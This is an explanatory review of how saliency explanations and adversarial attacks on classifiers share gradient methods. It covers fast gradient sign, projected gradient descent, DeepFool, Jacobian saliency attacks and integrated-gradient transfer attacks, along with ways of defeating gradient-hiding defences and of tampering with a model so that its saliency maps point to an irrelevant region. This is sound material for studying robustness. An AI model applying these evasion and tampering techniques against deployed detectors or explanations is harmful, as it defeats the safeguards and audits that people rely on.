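# What saliency explanations and adversarial attacks have in common

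## Background: classifiers, explanations and attacks

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an input that mattered to a machine-learning model's decision, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the model's decision changes. People use explanations to understand a model, and attacks to break one or learn how easily it breaks. Both usually start from the rate at which the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. Researchers have carried methods between the two fields since before deep learning became dominant in either.

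### Scores and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a class. For a grey-scale photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score and returns "yes" if it is above a threshold and "no" if it is below. With more classes, it computes a score for each and returns the class with the highest score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets the score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. Neural networks often turn their scores into probabilities as a last step, and the score before that step is called the logit.

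The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another. A small change to an input close to the boundary can move it to the other side.

A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has three features and one score,

f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3,

and its decision is "yes" when f is positive. The input (1, 1, 1) has the score 4 − 3 + 0 = 1, so the decision is "yes". The boundary consists of all points where 4·x1 equals 3·x2, which is a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The third feature has no bearing on it at all.

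### Gradients, saliency maps and attributions

The input gradient lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature when the others are held fixed. In the example it is (4, −3, 0). A small increase in x1 raises the score by four times as much, a small increase in x2 lowers it by three times as much, and changing x3 has no effect. Because f is linear, the gradient is the same at every input. A deep network's score is nonlinear, so its gradient varies between inputs and describes the score only near the input where it is computed.

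One can also take the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label and that training is meant to reduce. Either gradient takes little computation, because training already uses backpropagation to send derivatives backwards through the network and adjust its weights, and the same backward pass can continue to the input.

A saliency map shows how strongly each feature affects the output. The simplest kind shows the absolute values of the input gradient, here (4, 3, 0). More generally, an attribution method is any procedure that gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. Using the gradient for this has a known defect, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a score that depends on a single feature x. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the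 gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it raised the score from 0 to 1.

Their remedy is integrated gradients. It needs a baseline, a reference input x′ against which the method compares the actual input x. The method walks in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each entry of the average by the distance that feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

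Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

The result has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in score:

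Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, and it holds for networks made of the usual parts, kinks included.

Suppose the baseline in the running example is (0, 0, 0), which has a score of 0. The gradient is (4, −3, 0) all along the line from the baseline to the input, and every feature changes by 1, so the integrated gradients are also (4, −3, 0). They add up to 1, the change in score. They match the gradient only because each feature changes by 1. At (2, 1, 1), the gradient is still (4, −3, 0), but the integrated gradients are (8, −3, 0) and the score is 5. The gradient gives the effect of a further small change in the input, while integrated gradients divide the change in score from the baseline among the features.

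The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), which scores 4, the input (1, 1, 1) gets the attributions (0, −3, 0). The first feature now gets zero because it has the same value in the input and the baseline. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. For images, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest an all-black baseline, on the grounds that its score is close to zero.

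Completeness also does not determine the attributions uniquely. The attributions (0, 0, 1) add up to 1 as well, but they give all the credit to the one feature that has no effect. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are as many unknowns as features but only one prediction to match, so infinitely many solutions exist. Designers of attribution methods therefore add further axioms, such as requiring zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on. Sundararajan and his co-authors argued that such axioms, together with equal treatment of interchangeable features, single out integrated gradients among methods that follow one path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original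 uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods.

Even so, the choice of method is partly a matter of taste. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input. Another method, from economics, switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which attributes half the score to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

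### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the changes are small but, unlike ordinary noise, deliberately chosen to be the worst possible. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that the network labels a gibbon with high confidence after a faint pattern is added. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reproduce it in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. In computer security this is called evasion, and the typical case is a spam message that gets past a filter.

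Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as the setting for worst-case tests. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attackers still always know something about the target. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its features are pixels and has a fair idea of what its training pictures showed. With this knowledge, the attacker can carry out a transfer attack by training a substitute model, computing the attack on it, and trying the result on the real target.

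There are several ways to measure how small a change to an input is. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Attackers also often use L0, the number of features changed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner use L0, L2 and L∞, and warn that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

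The measures can disagree about which of two edits is smaller. Both of the following turn the running example's "yes" into a "no":

| Edit to (1, 1, 1) | New score | Largest change | Euclidean length | Sum of changes | Features touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x1 by 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lower x1 by 0.2, raise x2 by 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 2 |

The second row is the smaller edit when measured by largest change or Euclidean length, but the first row is smaller when measured by sum or count. A minimal edit, the smallest change that alters the decision, is therefore defined only relative to a stated measure. The table is also not enough to determine whether either edit produces an adversarial example, because that depends on the right answer, which the formula for f does not contain.

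A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the input that would have led to a different decision, presented to a person as the reason for the actual one. An example is "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan".

### December 2013 and before

Saliency maps and adversarial examples for deep networks both appeared in December 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score. They reasoned that if the score were linear, its weights would give the ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one picture it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. They computed this gradient in one backward pass and displayed its size at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values.

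"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether the bright regions in its saliency maps matched the objects by using the maps in an object-localization contest. An answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. The paper's network, which had learned only from class labels, missed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had also learned from locations. That is a respectable result for a network that was not trained to locate objects, but the contest tests whether a map highlights the object, not whether it is faithful to the network's computation.

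They also interpreted large derivatives in the map as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which are the pixels an attacker would want to find.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for such changes directly. Given a picture and a wrong label, they looked for the change of smallest Euclidean length that made the network return that label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, using the derivatives of the loss with respect to the picture. They succeeded on every network and every sample they tried, and they named the results adversarial examples. The network had correctly classified all the pictures in one set, but it labelled every altered version an ostrich.

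Their tests on handwritten digits show that a classifier's errors depend far more on the direction of a change than on its size. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 (a root-mean-square average over the pixels) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

The changes also caused some errors in other models. Changes computed on one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a differently built network trained on the same images, and 5.9% in a network trained on entirely different images. Random noise of similar size caused under 3% in both. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the networks' error rates to 98% and 43%, respectively. A transfer attack can therefore work without access to the target, but at this early stage it needed larger changes to work well.

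Both December papers list *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) first in their references. That paper defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the predicted class probability. It also noted that, for an input in the positive class, the gradient with its signs reversed shows which feature changes make the negative class more likely. The intended users were chemists who modify a promising compound to improve its properties, not adversaries.

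Attacks also have a longer history. Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from 2013 or 2014. They trace it to work from 2004 on spam filters, in which changing a few well-chosen words in a message fooled linear classifiers and left the message readable. The work most directly relevant to the overlap is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already presented in 2013, before the December pair. Their attack followed the gradient of the score to get malicious PDF files past a detector, and they credit the idea to a method for interpreting classifiers.

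That method comes from Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001). Golland had a classifier that separated schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a structure in the brain, but medical researchers could not tell from it how the shapes differed. So Golland computed the change that would make a given hippocampus look more like one from the other group while altering as little else as possible. For linear classifiers, and for the kind used in the brain study, this change follows the direction of the gradient, which was also used in 2013 to get malware past a filter.

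These shared methods raise three questions: how explanations can help attackers, how attacks can improve explanations, and whether the smallest edit that changes a model's decision explains the model or only exploits it.

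## The input gradient as saliency map and as attack direction

Explanations and attacks can share methods because both rest on the same approximation. Write g for the input gradient of a score f at the input x, and δ for a list of small changes, one per feature. The new score is then roughly

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ = f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each feature contributes its gradient entry times its change. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues shows the sizes of the entries of g. An attacker takes g as given and looks for the δ that moves the sum furthest. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out that raw input gradients are "exactly what many attacks use". They also worry about the common practice of smoothing noisy gradients before showing them to people, because smoothing can dim background pixels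 to which the model is sensitive.

### The best change under each size limit

Without a limit on δ the sum could grow for ever, so the best change depends on how one measures size. Suppose the attacker wants to raise f and has a budget of ε. (To lower f, reverse all the signs.)

If ε limits the largest change to any feature, each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do. The best plan is to move every feature the full distance, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. So δ = ε·sign(g), and the score rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues applied this to the loss and named it the fast gradient sign method:

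x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss).

For the panda picture their ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

If ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best change is the gradient g scaled to length ε. This is because g·δ is the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when δ points along g. The gain is ε times the Euclidean length of g.

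If ε limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker can gain |gᵢ| for each unit of change to feature i. The largest total gain is ε·max|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by changing only the most salient feature, by ε.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put the three cases into one lemma: the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of g is by definition the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. Largest change and sum of changes are each other's duals, and Euclidean length is its own. (The same duality underlies the explanation that Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give for why training against largest-change attacks produces saliency maps with few bright pixels.)

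In the running example, the gradient is (4, −3, 0) and the score has to fall from 1 to 0. The budget needed is the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

| What the limit applies to | Fall in score per unit of budget | Smallest edit that reaches the boundary | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 | (−1/7, 1/7, 0) | 1/7 |
| Euclidean length | √(16 + 9) = 5 | (−0.16, 0.12, 0) | 0.2 |
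| Sum of changes | max(4, 3, 0) = 4 | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The three attacks come from the same gradient but move the second feature by different amounts. It moves as far as the first feature in the top row, three quarters as far in the middle row and not at all in the bottom row. Under the limit on the largest change, the best attack is not unique, because the third feature can move by any amount up to 1/7 without helping or hurting the attack.

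The simplest saliency map shows the absolute values of the gradient's entries, here (4, 3, 0), while the fast gradient sign method uses only their signs. Multiplying the absolute values by the signs, feature by feature, gives back the gradient. An attacker can still work out the possible gain from the map alone. The sum of its entries is the gain per unit of ε when the largest change to any feature is limited, and its largest entry is the gain when the sum of the absolute changes is limited.

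For a linear model with n features and weights of average magnitude m, the sign attack moves the score by ε·m·n, while no single feature moves by more than ε. An image has so many pixels that invisible changes to them can add up to a large change in the score, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was enough to explain why adversarial examples exist. Their cleanest test used a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The sign attack is exact for a linear model, and with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) it raised the error rate to 99%.

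Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the gain's growth rate from n to the square root of n, since engineers give neurons with more inputs smaller initial weights. They proved this rate for untrained networks and found in experiments that it persists after training. They also found that the first-order formula closely predicted the damage from actual attacks, so the approximation is good for small changes.

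### Recomputing the gradient after each step

A linear score needs only one step. For a deep network, the obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness, does this with sign steps:

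xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss at xₜ) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe it as an older iterated attack restarted from many points around the input. (Their report prints the fast gradient sign formula without the sign. Anyone who implements it as printed gets a step along the gradient itself, which is the right direction for a Euclidean limit.)

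Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. A saliency map is therefore a limited guide to what would change the decision, because many nearly unrelated changes raise the loss about equally and the gradient at the original image gives only one direction. Some of the harmful changes had a negative inner product with the starting gradient, which means the first-order formula predicted a lower loss, but the loss rose. The agreement between harmful changes and the starting gradient also weakened as ε grew.

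DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for a minimal edit instead of the most damage within a fixed limit. For a linear score the smallest Euclidean edit is

δ = −f(x)·g / ‖g‖₂²,

which for the running example gives (−0.16, 0.12, 0), as in the table. For a curved score, DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the score and gradient, and steps again until the decision changes.

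The one-feature score f(x) = x² − 1 shows why the repetition matters. The boundary nearest x = 3 is at x = 1, a distance of 2. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the gradient is 6, so the first estimate of the distance is 8/6, or 1.33, which is a third too short. That step lands at x = 1.67, and the next two land at 1.13 and 1.008. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the method multiplies the total edit by 1.02 to cross it.

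With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class as the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, then moves the image towards the nearest rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest edit. On the image network GoogLeNet, its average edit was 0.19% of the image's length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, but DeepFool took ten times as long to compute. Part of the difference in edit size arises because the comparison measured Euclidean length, which the sign method is not designed to minimise, and used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

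Both attacks in effect compute a new signed saliency map at every step. They need to because of curvature, which also makes the maps unstable.

### Score, margin and loss

The approximation holds for any smooth function, so we still have to choose which function to differentiate. The running example has only one score, but for a classifier with many classes we can differentiate the score of the predicted class, its margin over a rival class (the difference between the two scores), or the loss. Saliency maps have mostly used the score, while attacks mostly use the loss or a margin.

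When Simonyan and colleagues generated synthetic images to show what a class looks like to a network, they preferred scores to probabilities. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried probabilities, and the images were less clear. Using scores makes sense for picturing a class, but a decision depends on how the scores of different classes compare. A patch of grey fur that raises the scores for "husky" and "wolf" equally will be bright in the map for "husky", but editing it won't help change the network's classification from husky to wolf.

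The loss takes the comparison into account. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability pᵢ that the network gives to the correct class i, and its gradient works out as

∇lossᵢ = −Σⱼ pⱼ (∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ).

Each bracket is the gradient of a margin, so the loss gradient is the negative of a weighted sum of margin gradients, with more probable rivals weighted more heavily. With only two classes, it points exactly opposite to the margin gradient. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) reached the corresponding conclusion about explanations, that backpropagating from a class's probability, unlike backpropagating from its score, gives a map that contrasts the class with the others.

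### Adding one function to every score

The difference between score and loss might seem a technicality. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that it can make a saliency map meaningless. The step from scores to probabilities is usually the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding any differentiable function h(x) to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged at every input, because the factor exp(h(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The decisions, the loss and the gradient of the loss therefore stay the same too. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇h.

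In the running example, we can give "yes" the score 4·x1 − 3·x2 and "no" the score 0 without changing any decisions. Adding 10·x3 to both scores changes the saliency map for "yes" from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 3, 10), so the brightest feature is now x3, which has no effect on any decision. The gradient of the loss at (1, 1, 1) stays at about −0.27 times (4, −3, 0), so the fast gradient sign method still lowers x1 and raises x2.

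Adding h changes the map because the map shows the gradient of a single score, while the model's predictions determine only the differences between scores. An attack on the loss uses only those differences. The weakness is therefore in the score gradient, not in explanation generally, and a map of the margin would have stayed the same after h was added. An attacker who used the altered "yes" score under a limit on the sum of changes would change only x3, which would lower both scores equally and leave the prediction unchanged.

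Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the trick on VGG19, a standard image network. They added up the activity at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every class score. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to build a heatmap from one of the network's late layers. The heatmap computed from scores moved to the top left corner for a football, a maze and a dog, while the one computed from probabilities stayed where it had been. Further training would not undo the change, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas note that anyone with access to a model repository could make this change, and that users would have trouble noticing it from the model's outputs.

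Unmanipulated networks often have score gradients that highlight the object. If the predictions do not force this, something else must cause it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that training leads the scores to follow the distribution of the data, so that the gradient of the "dog" score shows how to make a picture more typical of dogs. They tested this on small colour images by training one network to fit the data distribution more closely, one to fit it less closely, and one with a plain penalty on the size of its gradients. They then blanked out the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured how well accuracy held up. The closer fit and the plain penalty gave the best rankings, and the looser fit gave the worst.

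In their most telling result, the gradients of the network with the closer fit identified an ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. It is hard to regard a map as a description of one model's computation when it explains that model better by coming from another. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. The plain penalty worked about as well, though it was not designed to match the data distribution, so smoother gradients may account for some of the effect. Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless advise practitioners to avoid using score gradients as explanations where they can.

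The loss gradient has its own weakness, which they mention in an appendix. Adding a rapidly oscillating ripple of height 0.01 to the loss hardly changes its value anywhere, but can change its slope by any amount, depending on the ripple's frequency.

### Flat and hidden gradients

The loss gradient can also vanish when the network is confident. In the two-class case, it is the margin gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, which is then tiny. If we multiply the running example's score by 200, every decision and every minimal edit in the table stays the same, but the probability of "no" at (1, 1, 1) falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the loss gradient to zero. The fast gradient sign method then changes nothing and a saliency map of the loss is blank, even though the boundary is still 0.2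 away.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In one standard network, the loss gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles in a test sample at the first step of projected gradient descent, because the network's confidence had reached the maximum that the arithmetic could represent. A linear model gave no zero gradients on the same kind of bubbles. The paper solved the problem by attacking with a different loss, built from differences between scores.

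Ross and Doshi-Velez had found the same problem in defensive distillation, an early defence that divides the scores by a large number during training but not afterwards. On two of their three datasets, the sign attack on distilled models often returned the original picture unchanged. When they gave the distilled models adversarial examples computed on other networks, the apparent robustness disappeared.

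Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such false robustness was common. Of the nine defences they examined, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven depended on hiding the gradient. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. The authors' attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The two defences that did not hide gradients trained the model on adversarial examples.

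Suppose a defender rounds each feature of the running example to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score is now constant over small blocks of inputs and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.7 still turns the "yes" into a "no", but the saliency map is blank, so a reader might conclude that no feature matters. Athalye and colleagues get round such defences by leaving the forward pass unchanged and, on the backward pass only, replacing the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes its input, so they would treat its derivative as 1, which restores the gradient (4, −3, 0) and the saliency map. Against defences that use randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws.

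They also list signs a tester can use to recognise a hidden gradient. An attack with no limit on the size of the change could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed, and if it fails, the attack is at fault. It is equally suspicious if random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, or if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it.

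Newer papers test the gradient more directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, multiplies the gradient by a random direction and compares the result with the slope measured by stepping a short way along that direction. This tests the first-order formula itself, and the two numbers mostly differed by less than 0.01. A completely flat model would also pass, because both numbers would be zero, so *DRIFT* reports the length of the gradients as well. The test covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, while an attack has to reach the decision boundary. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. An attack that used random noise in place of the defence's gradient did about as well as one that used the gradient, which suggests that the gradient was little use to the attacker and that much of the apparent robustness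 was an artefact. According to the literature survey in *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure yet detects hidden gradients across deterministic, randomised and multimodal models and AI agents.

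## Attacks that choose their edits from a saliency map

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. Some attackers can instead change only a few features, but by as much as they like. A saliency map can help them choose which features to change, because it ranks features by their effect. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted the maps of Simonyan and colleagues for this purpose. They had malware in mind as well as images, since a program tolerates fewer edits than a photograph does.

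### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The attacker first picks a target class t, for example "7" for a picture of a handwritten 0. The attack then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class's output changes with each pixel. Each row is the input gradient of one class. With ten classes and 28 × 28 pixels, the table has 7,840 entries.
2. For each pixel, take the rate a at which the target's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the sum b of the rates for all the other classes. If a is negative or b is positive, the pixel's score is zero, because brightening it would work against the attacker on one count or the other.
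3. Give every remaining pixel the score a·|b|.
4. Set the pixel with the highest score to full brightness and remove it from the search.

The attack never undoes a change. It stops when the network returns the target class, when the number of changed pixels reaches a set maximum, or when no pixels are left to change.

In practice, few single pixels meet both conditions in step 2, so Papernot and his co-authors score pairs of pixels, adding the two a values together and the two b values together. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and the other has a = −0.5 and b = −6, so each fails one condition. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

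They tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. The network was small and undefended, digit recognition is one of the easiest image tasks, and the edits were visible white specks. People still named the digit correctly about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for the originals. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in 64.7% of attempts.

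Two of their side experiments bear on whether the map explains anything. When they started the attack from a blank image, it produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, so for at least some classes the map picks out strokes that a person would also associate with the digit. A smaller share of nonzero scores in the first map also roughly predicted that a wrong class would be harder to reach.

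The attack took less than a second per digit, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls it very slow. Both descriptions are fair, because the attack searches pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values and over 11 billion pairs. The attack has to search the pairs again after every change.

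### What the product adds to the gradient

A white-box attacker already has the gradient, so the score a·|b| is useful only if it leads to better pixel choices than the gradient alone. Whether it can do so depends on which outputs are used to compute the Jacobian.

Suppose they are the softmax probabilities. These always sum to one, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose between them:

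Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ = −∂pₜ/∂xᵢ.

This means b = −a. The two conditions in step 2 become one, and the score becomes a², the square of the positive gradient of the target's probability. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so the "saliency map" ranks pixels exactly as the gradient does. A pair's score is the square of the sum of its two gradients, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest gradients. Sorting the pixels by gradient finds them without a search over pairs.

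Logits have no fixed sum, so a and b can vary independently and the product can produce a different ranking. Papernot and colleagues used logits because they found that softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate. But logits bring back the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. In the running example, the logit is 4·x1 − 3·x2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the target is "no", its logit is constant, so a is zero for every feature, every saliency score is zero, and the attack cannot start. Subtracting half of the "yes" logit from both logits changes no probabilities, but x2 then has a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, and the attack correctly raises it. The attack therefore depends on a property of the logits that has no effect on the model's predictions.

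Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran both versions on the same networks, which amounts to a test of the product against the plain gradient. They counted the changed features for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach:

| Average number of features changed | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small colour photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (same ranking as the gradient) | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
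| Logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |

Both versions always succeeded, but the logit version needed two to three times as many changes, so the product made the attack worse here. The result reversed for networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the probability gradient vanish. On distilled digit classifiers, the probability version succeeded 0.1% of the time and the logit version 100%. The logits were therefore useful for getting around the vanishing gradient, which an attacker can also do by differentiating a margin.

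Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) give one reason why the logit version chooses poorly in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*. The sum b counts every other class equally, including classes to which the network already gives almost no probability. Suppose the target and one rival each have a probability of about one half, and two other classes have almost none. Brightening a certain pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the rival's at 3, and lowers the other two at 5 each. Then a = 1 and b = 3 − 10 = −7, so the pixel passes both conditions with a score of 7. But brightening it makes the target less likely, because the rival's logit rises faster than the target's and the other two classes have almost no probability to lose.

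To fix this, Combey and colleagues weight each rival's rate by its probability. They take the weights from the loss gradient for the target label, which already counts more probable rivals more heavily, so the improved saliency map uses the same quantities as the fast gradient sign method. A second variant also multiplies each rate by how much brighter the pixel can still get, since a steep gradient is of little use on a pixel that is nearly white. Both variants were faster than the original and changed fewer pixels.

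The variants by Combey and colleagues still changed more pixels than an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works in reverse, starting with all features free to change and repeatedly freezing those that contribute least to the change in the decision. But the variants are much faster, running more than 50 times as fast on small colour photos. Speed is therefore the main practical reason to use a saliency map in a white-box attack.

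*IWA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses integrated gradients to choose which features to change, on the grounds that changing the largest contributor must change the prediction. On records of network traffic with 122 features, its attack succeeded 93% of the time and changed 4.6 features on average. Projected gradient descent succeeded 99% of the time but changed 120. This difference is little evidence that integrated gradients choose features better than the plain gradient does, because the five attacks it was compared with all changed at least 58 features on average. A fair test would include an attack that changes equally few features but chooses them by the plain gradient.

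Integrated gradients are also likely to miss good features to edit, because a feature at its baseline value gets zero. In the running example with the baseline (1, 0, 0), x1 gets zero, although lowering x1 is the smallest single-feature edit that changes the decision. On a handwritten digit with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even though black pixels have the most room to brighten.

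### Integrated gradients in transfer attacks

The case for using saliency explanations is stronger in a transfer attack, because the substitute network's exact gradient is no longer the ideal direction. It includes peculiarities that the target does not share.

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, replace the gradient in the sign attack with integrated gradients computed from a black baseline:

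x′ = x − α·sign(IG(x)).

The minus sign makes the attack lower the score of the correct class. Brightness is never negative and the baseline is zero, so multiplying the average gradient by the distance from the baseline cannot reverse any signs. The attack therefore averages the gradient over dimmed copies of the picture (30 in the experiments) and changes each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its average. Pixels that are exactly black don't change, because their distance from the baseline is zero.

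The average has the same sign as the raw gradient at only 68% of pixels, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Huang and Kong don't consider this a problem, because closer agreement would strengthen the attack only on the network that produced the gradient.

Why should averaging help? Suppose that each gradient consists of a part that other networks share and a quirk of this one. The shared part survives averaging. If the quirks at any two points have correlation ρ, averaging over n points reduces their variance to a fraction

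ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of what it was. With uncorrelated quirks, 30 copies leave one thirtieth. With a correlation of 0.9, even infinitely many copies leave nine tenths. So averaging helps only if the points are different enough from one another, and dimmed copies of one picture are not very different.

Huang and Kong tested the idea by computing changes on ResNet-50, an image network. The table shows average success rates against five other networks under three limits on how much any pixel could change. All three attacks also used momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, and randomly resized the picture.

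| Direction of the step | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 27.8% | 42.5% | 70.2% |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 45.4% | 66.4% | 89.5% |
| Integrated gradients, random path | 63.4% | 85.9% | 98.5% |

The random path follows the line from the black image to the picture but adds noise at each point. It agrees even less with the raw gradient, at 58% of pixels, and attacks that use it transfer best.

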